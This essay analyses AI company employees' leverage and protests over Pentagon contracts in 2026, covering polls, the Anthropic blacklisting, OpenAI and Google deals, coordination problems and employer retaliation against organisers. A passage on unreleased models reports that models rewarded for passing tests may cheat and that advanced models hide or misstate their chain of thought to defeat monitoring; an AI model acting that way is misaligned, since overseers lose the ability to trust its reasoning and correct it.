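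American voters seem fairly comfortable with companies setting limits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, in which 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. ITIF (2026) also reports that 53% would let AI companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies must give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters two weeks later, also found more support than opposition for companies' freedom to set limits.

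These polls undermine the claim that a company defies the public when it refuses the Pentagon, but they do not show that the public wants employees to make the decision. Someone could want Sundar Pichai to set limits and still think he should ignore a staff petition. Both polls took place during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so opinions about Anthropic and the defence secretary may have affected the answers.

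Most of DeepMind's London staff presumably can't vote in the United States or Israel, the two countries whose armed forces they want Google to stop supplying. A critic could say this gives them even less right to influence those countries' defence. The staff could reply that they are only declining to take part in it.

### Directors, owners and customers

Some critics object that employees are not accountable to the company's shareholders. Under British law, directors must promote a company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to its employees and the wider community. American directors owe similar duties to the company and its shareholders. If directors turn away a large customer because of a staff petition, shareholders bear most of the loss and can replace the directors, but they have no such power over the employees who signed it.

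A practical objection is that Google could not run its cloud division if staff had to approve every one of its many business customers. Customers also want a supplier that will finish the job. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven after protests almost eight years earlier. The officials grew more worried when Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The Maven protesters, however, might well count the officials' reluctance as a success.

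Nolan points out that Google can also argue that rejecting the Pentagon's terms would bring serious legal and business risks. The Pentagon had already told its contractors to stop using products from Anthropic, the one leading AI company that refused. A director could reasonably decide that disputing the terms of one contract did not justify those risks.

However, courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors make honestly and with reasonable care, so their duty to shareholders does not force them to accept a military customer. Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, so outside shareholders could not outvote them. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The law therefore leaves the decision to directors, and staff can try to persuade them, as a large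 customer or investor would.

Google has shown that it can turn down military work without consulting staff about every customer. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg News reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources.

Turner's proposal would have given staff a limited role in such reviews. A panel of seven senior employees, two of them from the cloud division, would have advised on military contracts and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Management could have overruled the panel, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed this. Google never tried the arrangement, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but it answers the objection that staff would have to bargain over every customer.

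### Coinbase's ban on politics

Some executives want to keep political arguments out of the workplace altogether. The best-known attempt was at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2020 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company would concentrate on its mission rather than "broader societal issues" (Morris, 2020, *Coinbase wants to reject politics*). He called activism on such issues "a distraction from our mission" (Hackett, 2020, *There is no such thing as 'apolitical culture'*).

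Coinbase then offered several months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave because of the policy. On 8 October Armstrong told staff that about 60 people, or 5% of the workforce, had accepted. He could reasonably infer that most employees were willing to work under the policy.

The 5% doesn't measure how many people disagreed, though. Some of those who left may already have been looking for another job. Some who stayed may have disliked the policy but wanted to keep their unvested shares, which became easy to sell when Coinbase went public six months later. The departures also came after the ban on politics, so they can't show that political arguments had been driving people away.

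Pichai took a similar position in April 2024, days after Google dismissed employees over protests against Project Nimbus. In the last part of *Building for our AI future*, a long note to staff about reorganising the company, he praised Google's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" but told staff that "this is a business" and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also objected to conduct that makes co-workers feel unsafe. Roberts (2024), in *Google CEO's new memo on employee activism echoes progressive villain Coinbase*, likened the note to Armstrong's policy.

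Pichai has a point about the effect on co-workers. An Israeli engineer, or one with a relative in the US Army, may be miserable in an office where colleagues call the customer a murderer. Employees who joined to build products did not agree to work amid that argument every day.

But the rule does not neatly separate politics from business. CoinDesk's *Coinbase's 'Mission' Violates the Spirit of Bitcoin* (2020) objected that Armstrong wanted to be apolitical about some disruptions while pursuing a currency meant to disrupt the world. Coinbase later spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 US elections.

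Google's case is harder still, because an employee who asks whether the army will use Gemini to choose targets is asking about the company's product, not bringing in an outside cause such as abortion. Managers who ban that question as political have already decided that staff should have no say. Military contracts also drive some people away. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, resigned over the Pentagon deal and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass".

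### Whether protesters speak for their colleagues

Few employees sign petitions. The 2026 letter against the Pentagon deal had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google's parent company employs about 190,000 people, so roughly one in 190 had signed. Staff who didn't sign did not necessarily support the contract. The same researcher said that many had not heard of the letter or the deal, and Granovetter's threshold model suggests that others may have been waiting for more colleagues to sign first. Anonymous surveys are a better test of staff opinion because employees can answer without fear of being identified.

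For a survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies. They asked how respondents generally felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative, including only 7% who were extremely negative.

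The answers depended heavily on the project. The researchers asked each respondent about one of five imaginary contracts. Of those asked about using AI to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to take part, compared with 42% of those asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets in battle. Whichever contract they were asked about, few respondents said they would resign or protest publicly, and those who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it.

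Only 19 people considered the American battlefield project, so the 42% amounts to eight people. The 4% response rate is a bigger problem. If objectors were half as likely as everyone else to reply, they could make up a quarter of the replies but 40% of the profession. The researchers did partly test for this by removing references to defence from some invitations, which made no noticeable difference to the response rate.

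RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2021, including staff at defence contractors and large Silicon Valley companies, and graduates of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, and nearly 90% accepted the use of force to defend the United States and its NATO allies (Executive Gov, 2022). However, CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and that the survey's response rate was only 1.1%. At three big software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

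On these figures, people who oppose all military work are a minority, as the critics say, but people who oppose weapons that kill without supervision are not. Most of these respondents would probably reject the demand of the unions at DeepMind, which want to end all use of Google's AI by the US military. A petition that Turner organised in February 2026 asked only for "red lines" against particular uses, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. But both surveys predate ChatGPT and the war in Gaza, and they covered American companies, so they may be a poor guide to opinion in DeepMind's London office.

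Union votes are better evidence than surveys of whether tech workers want unions, because everyone in the bargaining unit can vote in secret. The results vary widely. Technical staff at The New York Times voted 404 to 88 for a union in 2022, staff at Kickstarter approved one by nine votes, and staff at Rockstar rejected one. A recognition ballot at DeepMind would show whether staff want a union, but not whether they want it to oppose the Pentagon agreement. Both sides would learn more from an anonymous poll of the whole office on that agreement than from another petition.

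### When a rival takes the work

If another company will do the work anyway, refusing it may achieve nothing, or make matters worse. Suppose that a careful company would cause harm *c* by accepting a contract, that its rival would cause harm *r*, and that the chance of the rival stepping in is *d*. Refusing reduces the expected harm only if:

**d × r < c**

If a rival is 90% likely to take the contract, refusing it reduces expected harm only if the rival would do less than about 1.1 times as much harm as the company would. If the chance is 50%, the limit rises to twice as much.

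For military AI, *d* is high. Other companies took over Google's work on Maven, and in 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted terms similar to Google's. Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did.

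It is much less clear that a rival would do more harm. A careful supplier makes a difference only if it keeps some control over how the customer uses its product. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, while Google's gave none. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee. If the guarantee holds, the Pentagon would have faced slightly stricter terms had it turned from Google to OpenAI.

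Turner adds that Google's safety work may not help on a classified network. Developers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's specialists could not read that reasoning on a network cut off from the company, and he doubts the military would have trained people to do it.

Staff can also try to reduce *d* by acting across several companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, groups representing workers at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI announced its own agreement the same day. Turner thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier, but nobody can test that now.

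Some employees would refuse even if they were certain a rival would do the work, because they think it is wrong to help kill people unjustly. The inequality is no argument against this view, because these employees disagree with the critics about ethics rather than about what would happen.

### Doubts among people who share the protesters' aims

Some people who want stricter limits on AI distrust staff power partly because staff own shares, so a safety measure that delays the next model could cost them a great deal of money. In 2023, while a share sale was pending, OpenAI's staff forced out most of a board whose legal duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

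Turner also argues that senior insiders' shares, friendships and pride in the company discourage them from confronting it. He imagines several of them threatening to resign together. Management could offer the most valuable ones a $15 million bonus to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would doubt the threat could work.

Unions have a different conflict of interest, because they exist to serve their members. If a government proposed a long pause in training large models and the companies warned of layoffs, a union of AI staff would come under heavy pressure to oppose the pause. Unite, one of the two unions at DeepMind, also represents workers in the arms industry. In 2016 its policy conference backed the renewal of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines to protect members' jobs, although the union opposed nuclear weapons in principle.

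Unions do not always put jobs first. In *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025), the elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union criticised Google's agreement to supply Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel. But the statement put no members' jobs at risk, so the union faced an easier test than Unite did.

None of this is a reason to leave the decisions to management, because executives usually own far more shares than their staff and a pause would threaten their business as well. The conflict of interest is a better argument for giving some power to people with no stake in the company, such as legislators or the independent ethics body that DeepMind's staff have requested.

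## Whether AI company staff still have leverage

Staff can influence company policy only if the company would lose something by ignoring them. They may be so hard to replace that their departure would seriously harm the company. They may be able to stop something it needs now, such as a service that customers are using or a model due for release. Or they may be able to damage the company's reputation with customers, recruits or regulators without stopping work.

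These three sources of leverage can change separately. A company with plenty of applicants may still fear a boycott, and an irreplaceable researcher may have no task that would matter if it were interrupted this month.

### Jobs and pay since 2022

Ordinary engineers have more reason to fear for their jobs than they did in 2018. After Google's layoffs in 2023 and 2024, Meghan Day, a Google engineer and treasurer of the Alphabet Workers Union, told The New York Times (2025) that workers had learned "we don't have that much leverage as individuals". In 2025, more than 2,000 Google employees petitioned for better severance pay and asked the company to exhaust voluntary buyouts before laying anyone off. About half as many had signed the letter against the Pentagon deal by early May 2026.

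In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 jobs, or 4% of its corporate workforce, and Fortune (2025) noted that the total could reach 30,000. Layoffs like these make dismissal harder to recover from, because anyone who loses a job for protesting has to compete with thousands of other applicants. They don't prove that a company could easily replace the people who remain.

The market for leading researchers is very different, as the pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars show. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries about people leaving. She adds that a new model may replace the old one before a recruit has finished learning about it. Her sources support the union, so they have a motive to stress their own value. But Fortune (2026) also describes delayed models and prominent departures at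 DeepMind, and a public fight between the company and its staff over defence contracts.

Alex Turner, who campaigned inside DeepMind against the Pentagon deal, thought only a few people had this kind of leverage. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he recalls thinking that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers resigned. He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps Jeff Dean alone, who is Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project.

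If Turner was right, most of the staff's bargaining power belongs to people who are close to management. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) still counts scarce talent among AI workers' strengths, but relies on Belfield's 2020 paper for this claim. Reis also notes signs that staff at technology companies have lately resisted military work less.

### How far AI can replace the people who build it

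AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that companies want to move money into AI and think it may even replace engineers.

A strike could still hurt a lab where AI does much of the work. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers stop work, and that AI does 60% of the lab's work without any help. The strike then affects only the remaining 40%, and the lab loses 12% of its output. But if a person has to choose each of the AI's tasks and check the results, the lab loses 30%, the same as it would without AI. It might even lose more output than before, since each researcher now directs much more work. AI's effect on leverage therefore depends more on whether the lab can do without the people who decide what code to write than on how much of it AI writes.

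Researchers who can invent new training methods are probably among the hardest staff for a lab to replace, but even their advantage may not last long. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent advances, including in AI research, have shocked their researchers. An unreleased version of Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Training methods are harder to check than proofs because testing them requires expensive experiments, but a model that can produce such a proof may soon be able to invent training methods too.

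Jacobin's *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley's Overlords* (2025) shares Liguori's confidence in strikes, arguing that tech workers can still bring the industry to a halt. But AI is increasingly good at much of the routine maintenance whose absence makes a strike effective. A research strike would withhold work that is harder to automate, but it would take longer to affect the company.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

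In 2026 a dispute over military contracts tested staff leverage at several companies. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract did not allow the military to use Claude for mass spying on Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Turner writes that contractors had until 8 July to accept it.

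Anthropic had much less time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that he accept the new terms by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

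The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, as Nolan reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). The government also cancelled Anthropic's contracts. According to Turner, Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in work for other customers. Hegseth dropped that demand, but Turner thinks it had already made businesses nervous about buying from Anthropic.

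Anthropic's staff had little to protest about, because their managers had taken the position that employees at other companies were asking for. Staff may still have influenced the decision, since Curi reports that researchers had complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal, though Amodei might have refused anyway. Executives who expect resignations may turn down a contract before anyone writes a petition. This leverage is easy to miss because there is no public protest to count.

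### How the letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to work

While Anthropic was refusing, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

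The letter gained signatures quickly. By 5.30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. By around 27 February the total had passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. On 28 February it was 666 (573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI), according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan counted nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the total at almost a thousand.

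Based on the February figures, about 0.3% of the staff of Google's parent company had signed. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its share was at least 0.9%. The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that every signer was a current employee but let signers withhold their names from the public, and about half did. This protected cautious signers, but managers could not tell whether the anonymous half included anyone they would struggle to replace.

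The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were describing a coordination problem, in which each company would refuse if it could count on the others to refuse too, but gives in because it can't.

The invented figures below show how this could happen. A company that signs gains some revenue and avoids government punishment, but angers staff and customers. The government can severely punish one company that refuses alone, but it can do much less to each company if all the leading suppliers refuse, because it needs at least one of them.

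| | If other companies sign | If other companies refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the contract | $200 million | $200 million |
| Punishment avoided by signing | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Loss from angry staff and customers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net gain from signing | $700 million | −$200 million |
| Decision | Signs | Refuses |

With these figures, companies that trusted one another would all refuse. The letter could help them do so by showing each chief executive that a rival's staff were also resisting, which made the rival more likely to refuse. It also increased the figure in the third row, the loss from angering staff.

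But a company that knows the others will refuse may still sign, because the Pentagon's only willing supplier might earn far more. If the contract were then worth $600 million, the company would gain $200 million by signing. A promise by the others to refuse would make signing more tempting, and only something that bound all the companies could stop a company from signing.

The letter also showed only what employees thought, but each company needed to know what its rival's executives would do. Not all the suppliers were part of the effort, either. Engadget reports that earlier that week Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified work, so the government already had one alternative to Anthropic.

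### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

The effort seemed to be working for a few hours on 27 February. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, then announced an agreement with the Pentagon later that day.

The contract lets the military use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to some conditions. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it will run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software, and not on devices that might control a weapon. It also lists domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its red lines. OpenAI (2026) adds that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would have let the companies coordinate on weaker limits than Anthropic wanted.

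Critics doubted the protections. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and employees complained internally. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation deserved more deliberation.

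Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI then amended the contract to prohibit surveillance of people in the United States, including through personal data bought from brokers, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash*. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, would need a separate agreement to use the models.

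This was the clearest concession any company made to its critics in the dispute. The main threat was to OpenAI's reputation, since no group of staff had stopped work and only one senior departure was public. Staff, customers and outside lawyers were all complaining at once, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to staff. The signers had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands, but it kept the contract and changed the wording, which usually costs a company less than giving up a deal.

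### The court brief and Google's hesitation

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to the case) warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI. They signed in a personal capacity, but one of them was Jeff Dean, whose support was more influential than most.

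Turner also sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that the company file a brief of its own. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it against Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

The employees' brief added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google, and Turner writes that it was one reason the talks ran into trouble. Employees can therefore delay a sale by damaging their employer's reputation with a customer. But this also gives executives a reason to show the customer that they will not give in to staff, so the brief may have made Google less willing to compromise in public.

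Meanwhile, Turner was trying to make a credible threat out of Dean's value to the company. He had posted in a large DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of organising in such channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately. This helped him collect about 250 signatures for his petition to Dean. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* mentions a letter to Dean from more than 100 Google employees, which was probably the same petition at an earlier count.

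Several senior employees signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai. The two men had lunch on 17 March, and Turner proposed that Dean lead the review panel he had designed, but Dean did not take up the idea. Nobody has reported that Dean threatened to resign, and Turner infers from the final terms that he did not.

Senior managers told Turner throughout March that Google's leaders would never accept "all lawful use". He did not believe them, but others may have. An employee who expects management to refuse anyway has no reason to risk joining a protest.

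### Google's April letter and agreement

Google staff wrote to Pichai in April as a deal came closer. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatories, including more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The total number of signatories soon passed 600.

They asked for more than the signers of the February letter had. In a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they wrote that the only guarantee against harmful uses was "to reject any classified workloads". They reasoned that Google's employees can't see what happens on the military's classified networks, so they would not know if somebody broke a rule. However, the broader demand left Pichai less room for a partial concession, such as the amendments OpenAI had made.

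News of Google's agreement broke on 27 April. Turner found out at 11.45 that night from a group chat, and he says the company never announced the deal internally. The contract names two purposes that Gemini is not meant to serve and "should not be used for": mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

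Google's deal drew less criticism than OpenAI's had, although its terms seemed weaker. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had "moved on" after two months of argument about OpenAI. The first company to sign faced most of the public anger, which made signing easier for the next. So staff can't rely on publicity having the same effect each time, particularly when many of their colleagues haven't heard of the deal.

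A threat to leave works only if the company can still avoid the loss by changing its decision. Jeff Dean had left Google by early August. Turner writes that Pichai tried to keep him, and that no public evidence links the departure to the Pentagon deal. Even if losing Dean damaged Google as much as Turner had expected, it did not change the contract, which Google had signed more than three months earlier.

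### Where the disputes stood in late 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company has won one of its two cases and lost the other. On 28 August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

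Under the second ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

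If the ruling stands, other AI companies will have to expect a larger loss from refusing the Pentagon, and their employees would have to threaten a larger one to persuade them to refuse. If the full court overturns the ruling, executives who sympathise with their staff will find it safer to refuse.

Staff protest at Google has moved from letters to resignations and the union drive. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that in October the BBC spoke to several workers who had recently left DeepMind or objected to its military work. Military contracts were still among the staff's grievances when the unions applied for a ballot in November.

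### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026, but much had changed besides the labour market.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology" | Reject all classified work |
| Signers | More than 4,000, about 5% of full-time staff | About 600 when Google signed (0.3% of staff) and 1,000 by early May (0.5%) |
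| Contract value | About $15 million | Unclear; Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million |
| Rival suppliers | Others took over after Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms |
| Government pressure | No known threat; the Pentagon was courting Google | The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and set a deadline for other contractors |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed |

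Part of the fall in the share of staff who signed is due to Google's growth, since even 4,000 people would be only about 2% of today's workforce. Staff in 2018 also had almost three months to gather names between the first press reports and Google's decision, while the April letter circulated only briefly before the deal. Google has since closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff used in 2018, so news of a petition spreads more slowly.

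Government pressure probably explains the different results better than money alone, since even $200 million would be a small sum for Google. In 2018, Google could give up Maven and lose little more than future military sales. In 2026, the government had just punished a competitor for refusing, and Turner had warned colleagues that Google was vulnerable because of its many government contracts and the competition cases against it. Staff normally hope that a regulator will take their complaints seriously, but here the government was the customer and wanted the company to ignore them.

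The 2026 defeat does not show that staff had no leverage left. According to Nolan, an open letter was still the main organised protest at Google at the start of May. Nobody had stopped work, whereas in 2018 the nine engineers refused to build the air gap. The new agreement gives staff a similar chance to refuse work, because Google promised to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and specialists have to make those adjustments. If they refused, managers would at least have to look for replacements, though they might find them. The April letter also faced a much harder test than the Maven protest did, because a few hundred signatures had to outweigh pressure from the US government.

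The three companies that faced the Pentagon's demand in 2026 responded differently. Anthropic refused, OpenAI signed and then tightened its terms, and Google accepted weaker terms. A larger share of OpenAI's staff than of Google's had signed the February letter, and OpenAI also had more trouble with its customers than Google did. This is consistent with pressure from staff and the public having an effect. But the three chief executives also hold different opinions, and a comparison of three companies can't separate the effect of those opinions from the effect of pressure.

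### Fears about unreleased models

A dispute about safety could give staff more leverage than one about a single customer, because training a new model depends directly on their work. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

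They worry partly about how the companies train models. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Researchers have often caught this by reading a model's chain of thought, but the most advanced models have begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. An outsider could not easily discover this, so the public depends on staff to report it.

Mills describes an internal debate but no petition or refusal to work, and it is unclear whether staff have acted together since. One reason they did not go further may be that management partly agrees with them. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Altman had also praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. Organising against executives is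 harder when they say they share the concern, as Turner found in March. Staff also disagree about the remedy, and a demand to delay a release would attract different supporters from a demand to stop training.

Some insiders would prefer to keep the strongest models inside the companies, an idea that Mills reports is part of the debate. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal could also weaken the staff's position. The company would have the best available substitute for its researchers. Customers and journalists would also know less about what the model could do, and their reactions are what give staff leverage over the company's reputation.

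Competition creates the same coordination problem as the Pentagon's demand. If Anthropic's researchers refused to train a model, OpenAI might train one first, so each group could reasonably hesitate to act without the other. A letter like "We Will Not Be Divided" could show how many people at each company were willing to stop. To do more, it would need conditional commitments. For example, signers could promise to stop work on a training run if a stated share of researchers at the other company did the same. Each side would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

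### What would settle the question

Scarce skills would be best tested as a source of leverage if a dozen leading researchers publicly threatened to resign over one named contract before the company signed it, without a job offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in 2023. If the company dropped the contract with no other obvious reason, scarce skills would still be enough in at least some cases. If it let the researchers leave and still released its next model on time, the case for relying on scarcity would be much weaker. Dean's departure can't serve as this test because nobody outside Google knows whether he made any demand.

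Companies already have some of the missing evidence, such as how long it takes to replace a researcher, how many candidates turn down offers, and the reasons they give. If refusals rose more at OpenAI after February 2026 than at rivals hiring for similar jobs, that would suggest the Pentagon deal had damaged its reputation among recruits. Without such data, outsiders have to judge staff leverage from pay packages and the accounts of former employees.

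A research strike by DeepMind's staff would be a harder test of their leverage to interpret. If Gemini fell behind, the company could blame ordinary delays, which it already had before the strike. Refusing one visible task, such as adjusting the safety filters for the Pentagon, would show more clearly whether staff have leverage, because Google would have to find someone else to do it or tell the customer to wait.

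The automation of AI research needs to be tested repeatedly, because any single result will soon be out of date. Researchers could ask each new model, including unreleased ones, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the model could not have seen. If models began to match the human inventors and report their own failures accurately, even the most highly paid researchers would have less leverage from withholding their work.

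## How companies deter and punish organisers

An employer can stop a campaign without changing employees' minds about its aims if enough of them decide that joining isn't worth the risk. An employee who weighs the odds joins if ΔpV + D > qC, where Δp is how much joining raises the chance of success, V is the value of success, D is the value of acting on principle, q is the chance of punishment and C is the harm it does. Dismissals raise q and C. An employer can also reduce the left side, for instance by making it hard for staff to find out how many colleagues agree with them.

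Most descriptions of employers' methods come from organisers. Sum and colleagues recruited their 44 interviewees through personal contacts, social media, an activist network's chat group and flyers at an organising conference. Most were full-time employees, and only three worked for subcontractors of large technology companies. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team withheld some results that employers might have used against unions.

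*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how employers used technology against union drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. Reiber and colleagues read 142 documents, including labour board filings, leaked company papers and organisers' own accounts. They deliberately left out employers' replies, and Reiber had helped to organise at Boston University. The study is good evidence that certain methods exist, but it can't show how often companies use them. Its cases also involve warehouse staff, baristas and academic workers, whom employers may treat differently from AI researchers.

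### Dismissal for breaking a rule

In 2019 three Google engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, organised colleagues against working for US Customs and Border Protection after finding internal documents suggesting that the company wanted the agency's business. Google dismissed them that November, along with Laurence Berland, for "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies", according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. The policies barred staff from searching for certain "need to know" documents.

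The following month Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers. She had written a pop-up that told colleagues about their right to organise. It appeared when they visited the website of IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired to advise it on labour unrest.

The five said Google was punishing them for organising, but Google denied retaliating. Duke recalled that staff had protested when Google introduced the rule on documents because they could see how managers might use it against people they disliked.

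The legal case lasted more than two years and produced no ruling on the dismissals. In December 2020 the NLRB's lawyers accused Google of spying on several workers and illegally dismissing Berland and Spiers, as Fortune (2020) reported. The agency had at first rejected the claims of Rivers, Duke and Waldman, but revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland settled privately, and the NLRB approved his deal in July 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Hearings began that August, then stopped while the two sides argued over internal documents and whether Google's legal chief, Kent Walker, had to testify.

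In March 2022 Google settled with the other four and with two colleagues who alleged unlawful questioning and discipline (O'Brien, 2022, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). The terms are secret, and none of the four got their job back. Their lawyer told Dave and Love that the fight had emotionally exhausted them. Spiers had pursued the case for two years because she wanted to return to work.

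Each dismissal raised the risk of organising for everyone at Google who was considering it. A rule on data access is especially useful to an employer if many people break it. Suppose that 500 employees a year open documents they don't need, and the company dismisses five of them, all organisers. The rule formally applies to everybody, but in practice only organisers risk dismissal. To prove this, they would need to know what happened to the other 495, and only the company has those records.

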